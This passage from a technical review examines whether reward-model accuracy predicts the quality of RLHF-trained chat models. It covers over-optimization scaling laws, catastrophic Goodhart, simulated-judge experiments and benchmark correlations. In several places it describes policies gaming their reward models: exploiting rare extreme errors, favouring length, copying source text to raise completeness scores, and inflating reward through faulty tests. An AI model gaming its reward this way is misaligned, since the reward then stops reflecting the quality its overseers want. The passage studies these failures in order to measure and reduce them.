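Because reward variance depends on the policy, a reward model can work well for one chat model and badly for another. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to one excellent answer and −1 to all others. A policy that sometimes writes that answer can learn from it, but a policy that almost never writes it gets −1 again and again and has nothing to learn from. A reward model that gives 1 to a different excellent answer could work for the second policy but not the first. Razin and colleagues use this construction, with policies of equal starting quality, to prove their theorem on different policies.

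They also trained six policies with each of four public reward models. The table shows the increase in gold reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the first row. "Imitation" marks policies trained to imitate answers from UltraFeedback, and "Instruct" marks Meta's chat versions.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
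| Pythia-1B, imitation | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, imitation | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B, imitation | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, imitation | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B scored only 74.5 on RewardBench, but it was clearly the best choice for one policy and close to the best for another. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was the least accurate and never produced the largest gain in gold reward.

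Choosing a reward model by its RewardBench score would still usually have worked well in this experiment. The top-scoring model was the best one for four of the six policies, including all three larger ones, although its lead on one of those three was within the margin of error. Other reward models were better for two of the smaller policies.

Razin and colleagues repeated the test on the three smallest policies with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt and usually normalizes the scores within that group. Again, no single reward model was best for all three policies. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced an increase of 0.067, compared with 0.131 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B. For Llama-3.2-1B trained by imitation, the differences were too small to show which reward model was best.

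### How too much optimization lowers quality

Flat scores mainly slow training down. In over-optimization, by contrast, the policy's score rises quickly but its answers get worse. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 by optimizing a policy against reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which were trained on their simulated judge's preferences.

They expressed the amount of optimization as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. It is 1.8 for 16 samples and about 10 for 60,000. With the starting gold reward set to zero, two curves fitted the results:

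best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α describes how quickly gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization pulls it down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

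Two reward models with the same α can give similar results under light selection and very different results under heavy selection. In an invented example, both have α = 1, but β is 0.25 for the first and 0.125 for the second. Best-of-2 gives them gold rewards of 0.39 and 0.42. With about 150 samples, the first reaches its peak of 1.00 while the second is at 1.50. With 60,000 samples, the first has fallen to 0.66 and the second has risen to 1.91.

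Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples and found that it also predicted results for up to 60,000. In reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward models grew. Larger reward models could therefore withstand more optimization. More training data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance.

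Gao and colleagues think gold reward falls mainly because the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stops helping. Random noise alone cannot explain the fall, because if the noise were independent and normal, gold reward would keep rising with the score, as in the first case above.

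The KL penalty did not prevent this in their experiments. With a stronger penalty, the policy stopped closer to its starting point, but its gold reward at any given distance was the same. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Fresh data can help more. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β · d · log k to the final gold reward. This supports Meta's practice of retraining its reward models on the latest answers.

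One result from Gao and colleagues supports the usual tests. Reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs seemed to withstand optimization about equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, though Gao and colleagues call the evidence weak. Unlike accuracy, loss also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and their reward models all learned from the same gold standard. Wen and colleagues later found pairs of reward models with similar accuracy that differed widely in over-optimization.

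These curves describe models from the GPT-3 family, which are small by current standards, and a simulated judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's choices between answers in place of the gold reward. They found that over-optimization still occurred. The reinforcement learning curve fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain.

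Lambert says in the slides for his RLHF course that the same pattern is common in training runs, with the reward continuing to climb while results on other tests peak and then decline. He adds that the reward model's scores can improve on validation data too. In that case, checking the scores on prompts the policy did not train on would not reveal the problem.

### Rare errors and extreme scores

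A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on its test pairs and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model ranks every answer correctly except this one, which it ranks first. Only 0.02% of pairs drawn from the policy's answers contain the bad answer, so the reward model is at least 99.98% accurate.

Best-of-16 would select the bad answer only 0.16% of the time, but reinforcement learning could make it the usual response. If the bad answer scores one point above the others, the others all score about the same, and β is 0.1, the best attainable policy multiplies the bad answer's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, and produces it 69% of the time.

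In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2024) state the general result that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the gap between the trained policy's gold reward and the highest gold reward any policy could have achieved. A reward model's error is averaged over the answers in its data, but regret depends on the answers the policy writes after training. Optimization can lead the policy to often write answers that were almost absent from that data.

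A KL penalty should help, because it discourages large changes to the policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how well it protects depends on how often extreme errors occur. The paper treats the reward model's score as the gold reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential function. A normal distribution is light-tailed, because its extreme values become rare much faster.

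Equally accurate reward models can differ in how much KL divergence a policy needs to exploit a rare answer. Suppose an answer scores 1,000 points above average and the starting policy writes it once in a million attempts. A new policy that writes it 1% of the time raises the average score by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If another answer scores a million points above average and has a starting probability of one in a trillion, writing it once in 100,000 attempts gives the same 10 points with a divergence of 0.00015. The policy's other answers are unchanged, so average quality barely changes.

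This doesn't work when the tails are light. If an answer that scores 1,000 has a starting probability of e^(−1000), raising that probability to 1% produces a KL divergence of about 10, and the KL penalty can then outweigh the gain in reward.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy can reach any given average score with an arbitrarily small, nonzero KL divergence from the starting policy. If the heavy tail comes from the error and not from the gold reward, such a policy may be no better than the starting one. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem does not show that training will find such policies.

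A similar result holds for keeping only answers that score above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n sampling with very large n. If the error is independent of the gold reward and has a sufficiently heavy tail, the average quality of the selected answers returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise average quality without limit.

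Accuracy barely reflects a heavy tail in a reward model's errors. An error that occurs in one answer in a million affects about two in every million random pairs, and a misranked pair lowers accuracy by the same amount whether the score is wrong by one point or by a thousand.

Open reward models have shown little sign of this fault so far. Kwa and colleagues examined two, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. On 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores were close to a normal distribution. Its scores on random strings of text were less clear and included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

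They also searched for the strings that Starling scores highest. A model that wrote the best one 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, since best-of-60,000 sampling has a divergence of only 10.

These tests covered two fairly small reward models, and light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are harmless. The reassuring theorem requires the error to be independent of the gold reward, and Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice. A reward model that overrates long answers, for example, makes larger errors on some kinds of answer than on others. Limiting the range of the scores would rule out the catastrophic case, but a policy could still exploit smaller errors of this kind.

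## Experiments that use a simulated human judge

Human ratings are an expensive way to test whether reward-model accuracy predicts chat-model quality. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also points out that using them makes both training and testing rely on human approval, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in the other.

Researchers can avoid both problems by using a reward model in place of the human judge, as Gao and colleagues did. Other reward models serve as imperfect copies of this judge. The researchers optimize one policy against a copy and another against the judge itself, and the judge scores both. The difference between the two average scores is the quality lost by training on the copy. Because the judge can score as many answers as needed, the researchers can compute this loss almost exactly for any pair of trained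 policies.

### Ten reward models that take turns as judge

Wen and colleagues used this method to test accuracy as a predictor. They combined eight public datasets into 112,400 preference pairs, kept 7,052 for validation and trained ten reward models on the rest. All ten started from Meta's Llama-3-8B chat model but differed in the share of training labels that the researchers had flipped at random, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. Labels flipped at a lower rate were also flipped at every higher rate, so a dataset with 10% of its labels flipped and one with 25% flipped would disagree on 15% of labels.

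Each of the ten reward models served as the judge, with the other nine as copies, which gave 90 judge-copy pairs. Accuracy here means how often a copy agreed with the judge about RewardBench's stored answers.

The policy was also the Llama-3-8B chat model, and it answered the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench. For best-of-n sampling, it wrote 1,280 answers to each prompt, and all ten reward models scored them, producing almost 35 million scores. The researchers also trained the policy with PPO and no KL penalty. Each method produced only ten optimized policies, one per reward model, so the 90 results are not independent.

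### The normalised drop ratio

Let J(π) be the average score that the judge gives to policy π's answers. Wen and colleagues' measure of the outcome, the normalised drop ratio, is

NDR = (J(π_copy) − J(π_start)) / (J(π_judge) − J(π_start))

where π_copy is the policy optimized against the copy, π_judge is the one optimized against the judge with the same settings, and π_start is the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy scores 2, training on the judge raises this to 6, and training on the copy raises it to 5. The ratio is 3/4, so the copy delivered three-quarters of the possible gain.

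A ratio of 1 means that using the copy lost none of the gain. At 0 the policy is no better than at the start, and below 0 it is worse. The share of the gain lost is 1 − NDR. Wen and colleagues use the ratio to estimate "policy regret", a name that suggests a loss, but a higher ratio means a smaller loss. So when they report that accuracy is positively related to regret, they mean that more accurate copies produced better policies.

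Dividing by the judge's own gain removes differences in scale between judges. It also avoids calculating strict regret, which compares a policy with the best possible one at the same KL divergence, a policy nobody can find. In best-of-n sampling, no copy can do better than the judge at picking the judge's favourite from the same answers, so the ratio never exceeds 1. With PPO, the ratio has no such limit, and if training on the judge's own scores goes badly, the small denominator can make it very large or very negative. The PPO results did contain more extreme values.

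### How well accuracy predicted the outcome

| Relationship between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate copy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 if the more accurate copy always gives the better result. Leaving ties aside, the Kendall correlation means that a developer who chose the more accurate of two reward models would have gotten the better result in about 83% of comparisons for best-of-n and 73% for PPO. The last row gives the most accurate copy 1 point if its policy ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Picking one of nine copies at random would average 0.31.

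Wen and colleagues call the relationship between reward-model accuracy and chat-model quality weak, but accuracy predicted quality clearly better than guessing. The ten reward models were easier to tell apart because some learned from much noisier labels than others. Accuracy should be less helpful to a developer choosing between two strong reward models with similar accuracy.

The Spearman correlation of 0.610 for PPO in the main experiment is also uncertain. A further test with the same reward models and no KL penalty gave 0.484, and the paper does not explain the difference. With penalties of 0.05 and 0.10, the correlation rose to 0.669 and 0.627, perhaps because a policy that stays close to its starting point behaves more predictably. But the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.516 to 0.396 and 0.375, so the most accurate copy tended to rank lower.

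Accuracy also helped predict answer quality for reward models that other developers had released. Wen and colleagues used these models for best-of-32 sampling and had GPT-4o grade the selected answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to select better answers, but models with similar scores still gave noticeably different results.

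### Why equally accurate copies gave different results

If two reward models swap the roles of judge and copy, the accuracy stays the same, because they still agree on the same pairs. If errors were independent normal noise, as in the simple case described earlier, the normalised drop ratio for best-of-n would also stay the same, because it would equal the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores. In the experiment, however, the ratio showed no obvious symmetry.

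An invented example shows how this can happen. Two reward models score three answers, which the starting policy writes equally often.

| Answer | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |

A and B rank two of the three pairs the same way, so each is 67% accurate when the other is the judge. Suppose training makes a policy write only the answer its reward model scores highest. If A is the judge, the policy trained on B writes answer 2, and its average score under A rises from 3.67 to 5, out of a possible 6. The ratio is 0.57. If B is the judge, the policy trained on A writes answer 3, and its average score under B falls from 2.33 to 1. The ratio is −0.36. On the pair where the reward models disagree, A's scores differ by one point and B's by five.

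The choice of judge also affected over-optimization. Selecting from more answers hardly ever lowered the gold reward when the judge was the reward model trained on the original labels. With the judge trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward eventually fell for nearly every copy, including copies about as accurate as those in the first case.

### Which answers and prompts make a good test

Wen and colleagues also varied the test pairs to see which kind best predicted the outcome. They ranked several answers to each prompt by the judge's score, then drew the better and worse answers in each pair from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs combined a high-ranked answer with a middle-ranked one for PPO, and a middle-ranked answer with a low-ranked one for best-of-n.

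The PPO result makes sense because heavy optimization depends on the top of the ranking. The best-of-n result is harder to explain, since choosing the best of 1,280 answers also depends on the top of the ranking. Wen and colleagues attribute it to best-of-n being a milder form of optimization. Another possible reason is that random flips damage the whole ranking, so any pairs that show how noisy a reward model is will help predict its results.

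Replacing RewardBench's original answers, which came from many models, with the policy's own answers made no consistent difference. The Spearman correlation fell from 0.753 to 0.644 for best-of-n and rose from 0.610 to 0.648 for PPO.

Changing the prompts had a larger effect. For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.610 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on the other categories correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. For PPO, even accuracy on mathematics correlated at only 0.145, possibly because training on one kind of prompt also changes how the policy answers others. Paraphrasing the test prompts did little harm to the predictions for best-of-n, but the correlation for PPO weakened steadily as the researchers paraphrased more of the prompts.

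*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a stronger effect of the same kind. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the outcome and was much less useful for choosing a reward model than accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set.

Using five answers per prompt instead of two, which gives ten pairs per prompt, also raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Other measures of ranking quality had correlations about as high as accuracy did. Expected calibration error, which measures whether a reward model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right, had correlations of only 0.173 and 0.063.

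Ranking five answers takes annotators more work than choosing between two, so Wen and colleagues also compared tests with the same annotation budget. They simulated annotators who made more mistakes on close pairs, and counted the comparisons needed to sort the answers. For best-of-n, adding answers was a better use of the budget than adding prompts, although the benefit soon levelled off when the budget was small. For PPO, adding answers had no significant advantage. In their conference slides, Wen and colleagues recommend more answers on a fixed budget without mentioning the PPO result.

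### The accuracy paradox

In the results so far, higher accuracy usually helped. But *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones did.

The experiments used QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that a model answers from supplied passages. It has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for validation and 948 for testing. Separate reward models assessed whether answers were relevant, factual and complete. The policies were T5-small, T5-base and T5-large, older language models that are much smaller than current chat models.

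Chen and colleagues varied accuracy by using reward models trained for different numbers of steps. They used PPO to train policies against these reward models, stopped any run in which the policy moved too far from its starting point, and had another reward model judge the results of each task.

| Task | Reward model's training steps | Reward model's accuracy | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
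| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

They report that the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model on all three tasks and at all three sizes. They suggest that highly accurate reward models cause the policy to overfit, but did not test this directly. For T5-small, they found that the reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. This only partly fits the theory that higher reward variance speeds up learning.

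Chen and colleagues describe the judges as independent and highly accurate, but the judges were barely more accurate than the best reward models in the experiment. Their accuracies are identical to those that Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported for their own reward models in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, the paper that introduced QA-FEEDBACK. The judges are therefore probably those models, which have the same architecture as the ones under test and learned from the same dataset. Such judges should, if anything, favour policies trained on the most accurate reward models, because those resemble the judges most, so shared errors don't obviously explain the paradox. But the judges are wrong in 22% to 30% of test cases, so their verdicts are poor evidence of small differences in quality.

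The completeness judge can also give a worse answer a higher score. When Wu and colleagues trained a policy without the relevance reward, its completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74, but its average answer grew from 102 to 179 words or word pieces because it was copying large amounts of text from the passages.

Chance could also produce much of the pattern. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed and pick out the best-performing policies. If ten reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate would produce the best policy only one time in ten. Finding that the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model therefore does not show that quality falls at high accuracy. Separating a real decline from ordinary variation would require repeated runs.

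Even a real decline might not be due to accuracy, because longer training also changes the size and spread of a reward model's scores. And if the relevance and factuality models follow Wu and colleagues' design, their accuracy is the share of sentences or parts of sentences that they classify correctly, not preference accuracy. Chen and colleagues caution that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward-model architecture.

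The experiment gives developers a reason not to assume that a reward model's last checkpoint is the best one for training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar case with newer models. Their judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. They trained smaller generative reward models on the judge's choices, then used them to train story-writing policies with an online form of DPO. In this method, the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the reward model to compare. One reward model's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% during training, but the checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final checkpoint did.

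Large gains in accuracy still tended to help. Raychev and colleagues rated policies in Elo points, which are based on head-to-head comparisons. When the reward model gave its verdict without reasoning first, the policy peaked at 961 points if the reward model had been trained for the task and at 476 if it had not. When the reward model reasoned first, training it also raised the policy's peak, but the policy then fell to 501 points by the end, below the 542 reached with the untrained reward model. Neither result supports a general rule that moderate accuracy is best.

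### Random flips and systematic errors

Flipping labels gives researchers precise control over the amount of noise, but random errors are unusually easy for a reward model to average out. Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and a researcher flips 20% of the labels. The share of labels favouring A becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

With unlimited data, random flips would reduce A's lead under the Bradley-Terry formula from 2.20 points to 1.05, but A would still score higher. Random flips lower accuracy only because real datasets are limited. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomly corrupting a quarter of the training labels lowered a reward model's RewardBench accuracy only from 84.3% to 80.4%.

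Systematic errors don't average out. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) shows that in reinforcement learning from comparisons, flipping a random share ε of labels multiplies the average update by 1 − 2ε, which shrinks it but keeps its direction. If the labels sometimes favour whichever answer came first, the update gains a term unrelated to quality. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models are likely to absorb biases that annotators share, for example because the annotators work under the same conditions.

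How much harm an error does also depends on whether the policy can exploit it. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), a study of models that reward their own answers, errors tied to the policy did substantially more harm than the same number of independent errors. Rewarding wrong answers was also worse than failing to reward right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) finds that systematic errors act much like noise when the policy cannot turn them into reward. In one case, faulty programming tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems.

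Wen and colleagues' main experiment may therefore make accuracy look more useful than it is for ordinary reward models, whose errors differ in kind as well as number. They also ran experiments with best-of-n sampling in which they varied the reward models in other ways. Accuracy predicted the outcome much less well for reward models trained on different amounts of the data than for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes trained on the same data. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models in the first group may have been too similar in accuracy to rank reliably.

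Their judges were also unusually easy to imitate. In the main experiment, the judge and its copies were the same size and started from the same model. Every pair of reward models appeared twice with the roles reversed, so in half of the 90 cases the judge was trained on noisier labels than its copy. Real reward models are simpler than the human judgement they imitate, because human preferences are too complex to capture fully. Researchers therefore generally choose a judge much larger than its copies, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains.

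### How far to trust the judge

The best evidence for simulated judges comes from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained models with several methods, once on simulated preferences and once on human ones. Simulated judges evaluated the first set of models, and human judges evaluated the second. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 counting only the models the researchers trained themselves. The simulated labels cost about one-fiftieth as much as human ones.

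A single consistent judge gave misleading results about over-optimization, however. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another, but its choices varied less than theirs. Dubois and colleagues therefore used 13 simulated annotators and flipped 25% of their choices at random. Random flips can make a simulation more realistic, even though they represent a reward model's errors poorly. The close match with human rankings concerns training methods, so it does not show that a simulated judge can rank policies trained on reward models of different accuracy.

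One way to check for a judge's biases is to repeat the evaluation with another judge. The main trends in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* held up with a different gold reward model and with a GPT model as judge. Raychev and colleagues had less success with this check. They mainly found that reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, yet those that answered directly trained policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of reward model were also trained differently. The judge was a Qwen3 model that answered directly, so it may have shared preferences with the reward models that did the same.

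A larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of these settings and chose the story from the policy trained with a direct-answer reward model 42 times, which is close to chance. In one setting, it chose that policy's story in 17 of 40 pairs. The original judge had rated the same policy well above the other policy, even though 94% of its stories began with the same line.

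## Experiments that train chat models with different reward models

Several research groups have trained chat models with ordinary reward models, then evaluated the chat models using human votes, standard benchmarks or a language model following detailed instructions, rather than a simulated judge. Each reward model requires a separate chat-model training run, so these experiments compare fewer than 20. Some found a strong correlation between reward-model accuracy and chat-model quality, and others found almost none.

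### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and checked it against the votes of real users. One part of PPE contains 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, each with a visitor's vote. The other part measures correctness with 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following, each with 32 answers that a program can mark as right or wrong.

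Frick and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by DPO nine times, using a different reward model to label the training pairs each time. They chose popular, general-purpose reward models near the top of RewardBench, partly because such models should be the hardest to tell apart. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena, whose visitors later judged the trained models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

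| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Accuracy on correctness | Rank correlation over 20 chat models | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 0.89 | 1189 |
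| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The untrained Llama model scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Only the first four reward models clearly improved the chat model, while the last four left its score about the same. On the usual Elo scale, the 44-point gap between first and last place means that voters would prefer the best chat model to the worst about 56% of the time.

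Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the Arena scores better than any other kind of measure. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. The overall accuracies in the table give 0.71, and accuracy on correctness gives 0.60.

Rank correlation was almost useless for predicting the Arena scores; the correlation between the two was −0.05. To calculate rank correlation, Frick and colleagues used the reward model to pick the winner of every pair, ranked the 20 chat models by how often they won, and compared this ranking with the one from human votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest rank correlation of the nine reward models, but it had the lowest accuracy and did not improve the policy.

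Each chat model appears in about 1,600 pairs, so a reward model can misjudge many individual pairs and still rank the chat models correctly. But DPO learns from the individual judgments, so those errors can affect training. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing finished models.

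A reward model's weakest areas may matter more than its average. Frick and colleagues put the accuracies for different kinds of prompts, such as coding, mathematics and easy questions, on a common scale. Scores near the bottom of each reward model's range predicted the outcome better than those in the middle or at the top, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. However, a rise from 0.77 to 0.80 over nine reward models is far too small to establish this.

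Accuracy may predict chat-model quality partly because reward models give higher scores to the same style that human voters prefer. After Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for features such as length and formatting, the correlations with human preference accuracy fell slightly, while those with correctness did not change. A baseline that picks the longer answer agreed with 59.8% of the human votes. Three of the nine reward models did worse, including OffsetBias, which was nevertheless used to train one of the four chat models that clearly improved.

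Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse chat models. But all nine reward models had done well on the benchmark, so their scores differed little, and developers may have tuned their models to it. The result therefore doesn't mean that a high RewardBench score is harmful. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they see as a possible sign of such tuning.

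### What nine reward models can establish

A correlation over nine reward models is very uncertain, even if every Arena score is exact. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to another scale:

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

where n is the number of reward models. For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and its standard error is 0.41. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.22 to 1.82. Converting these limits back gives a correlation between 0.22 and 0.95. At the lower limit, accuracy would account for about 5% of the variation in chat-model quality, and at the upper limit for about 90%.

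Even this interval is probably too narrow. The formula treats the nine reward models as independent, but six of them come in pairs that share a developer. Frick and colleagues also compared seven measures on seven categories of human preference data and five measures on five correctness tests. The strongest of so many correlations would tend to be weaker in a new experiment.

The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which had the highest accuracies and trained the two best chat models. Without them, the correlation between overall accuracy and Arena score falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Four of PPE's nine authors helped to develop Athene, so these two models provide little independent evidence.

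Researchers would need about 90 reward models to estimate a correlation of 0.77 precisely enough that the lower limit of its confidence interval is within 0.1 of that value. That would take 90 training runs and, with as many votes per chat model as Frick and colleagues collected, about 91,000 votes.

### Best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models

Best-of-n sampling requires no training, so researchers can test many more reward models. Malik and colleagues used this method to check RewardBench 2, their benchmark, which has one good and three bad answers per prompt. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and whether an answer addresses the question.

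A sixth category, Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It tests whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the gaps among the correct answers.

The best-of-n test used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Ai2's Tulu 3 chat model trained only on example answers. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. Each of the 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the average quality of the selected answers was 0.87, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.91.

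Scores on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 predicted results on mathematics and coding tests especially well. Scores on the factual accuracy part had the highest correlation with the overall result, perhaps because spotting false statements helps with many tasks.

This is the strongest evidence that accuracy predicts how useful a reward model will be, but two choices in the experiment made a high correlation more likely. Malik and colleagues included deliberately bad reward models, so quality varied widely. They also chose a fairly weak chat model to write the answers. Stronger chat models got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The correlation may therefore be lower for a developer who wants to improve an already strong chat model.

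### Why PPO results level off

Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO using each of 17 reward models. They tested each resulting policy on nine benchmarks and reported its best checkpoint across several training settings. Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 before this training. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which Ai2 had trained from the same SFT model, scored 60.3.

The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the policy. Best-of-16 and PPO scores come from different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

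| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a Tulu model, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built from a Tulu model, with other prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

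Very low accuracy hurt the policy. The worst reward model chose the good answer only 6.1% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and PPO with it reduced the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. But among the nine matched reward models in the first row, PPO scores differed by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on RewardBench 2, while the one that scored 68.5 produced a slightly worse policy.

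Because of this plateau, a developer can use accuracy here to rule out a very poor reward model, but not to rank those that are good enough. Raising a matched reward model's score from 49.8 to 68.5 would have had no measurable benefit for this policy under PPO. It would still have helped with best-of-16 sampling, where the lowest-scoring of the nine reward models was clearly the worst at choosing answers. Across these nine models, RewardBench 2 scores correlate with results at 0.71 for best-of-16 and −0.26 for PPO.

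The policy, the data or the benchmarks may have caused the plateau more than the reward models did. Tulu 3 8B DPO was trained on the same preference data as most of the reward models and reached almost the same score without a separate reward model. With a stronger policy or harder benchmarks, chat models trained with the more accurate reward models might score higher than the others.

Reporting only the best checkpoint also hides how stable each policy is after its peak. Two reward models can lead to equally good policies at their peaks, but one policy may get worse soon afterwards while the other remains stable. A developer who can't tell when to stop training would prefer the reward model whose policy remains stable, but these results don't show which one that is.

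### When the reward model does not match the policy

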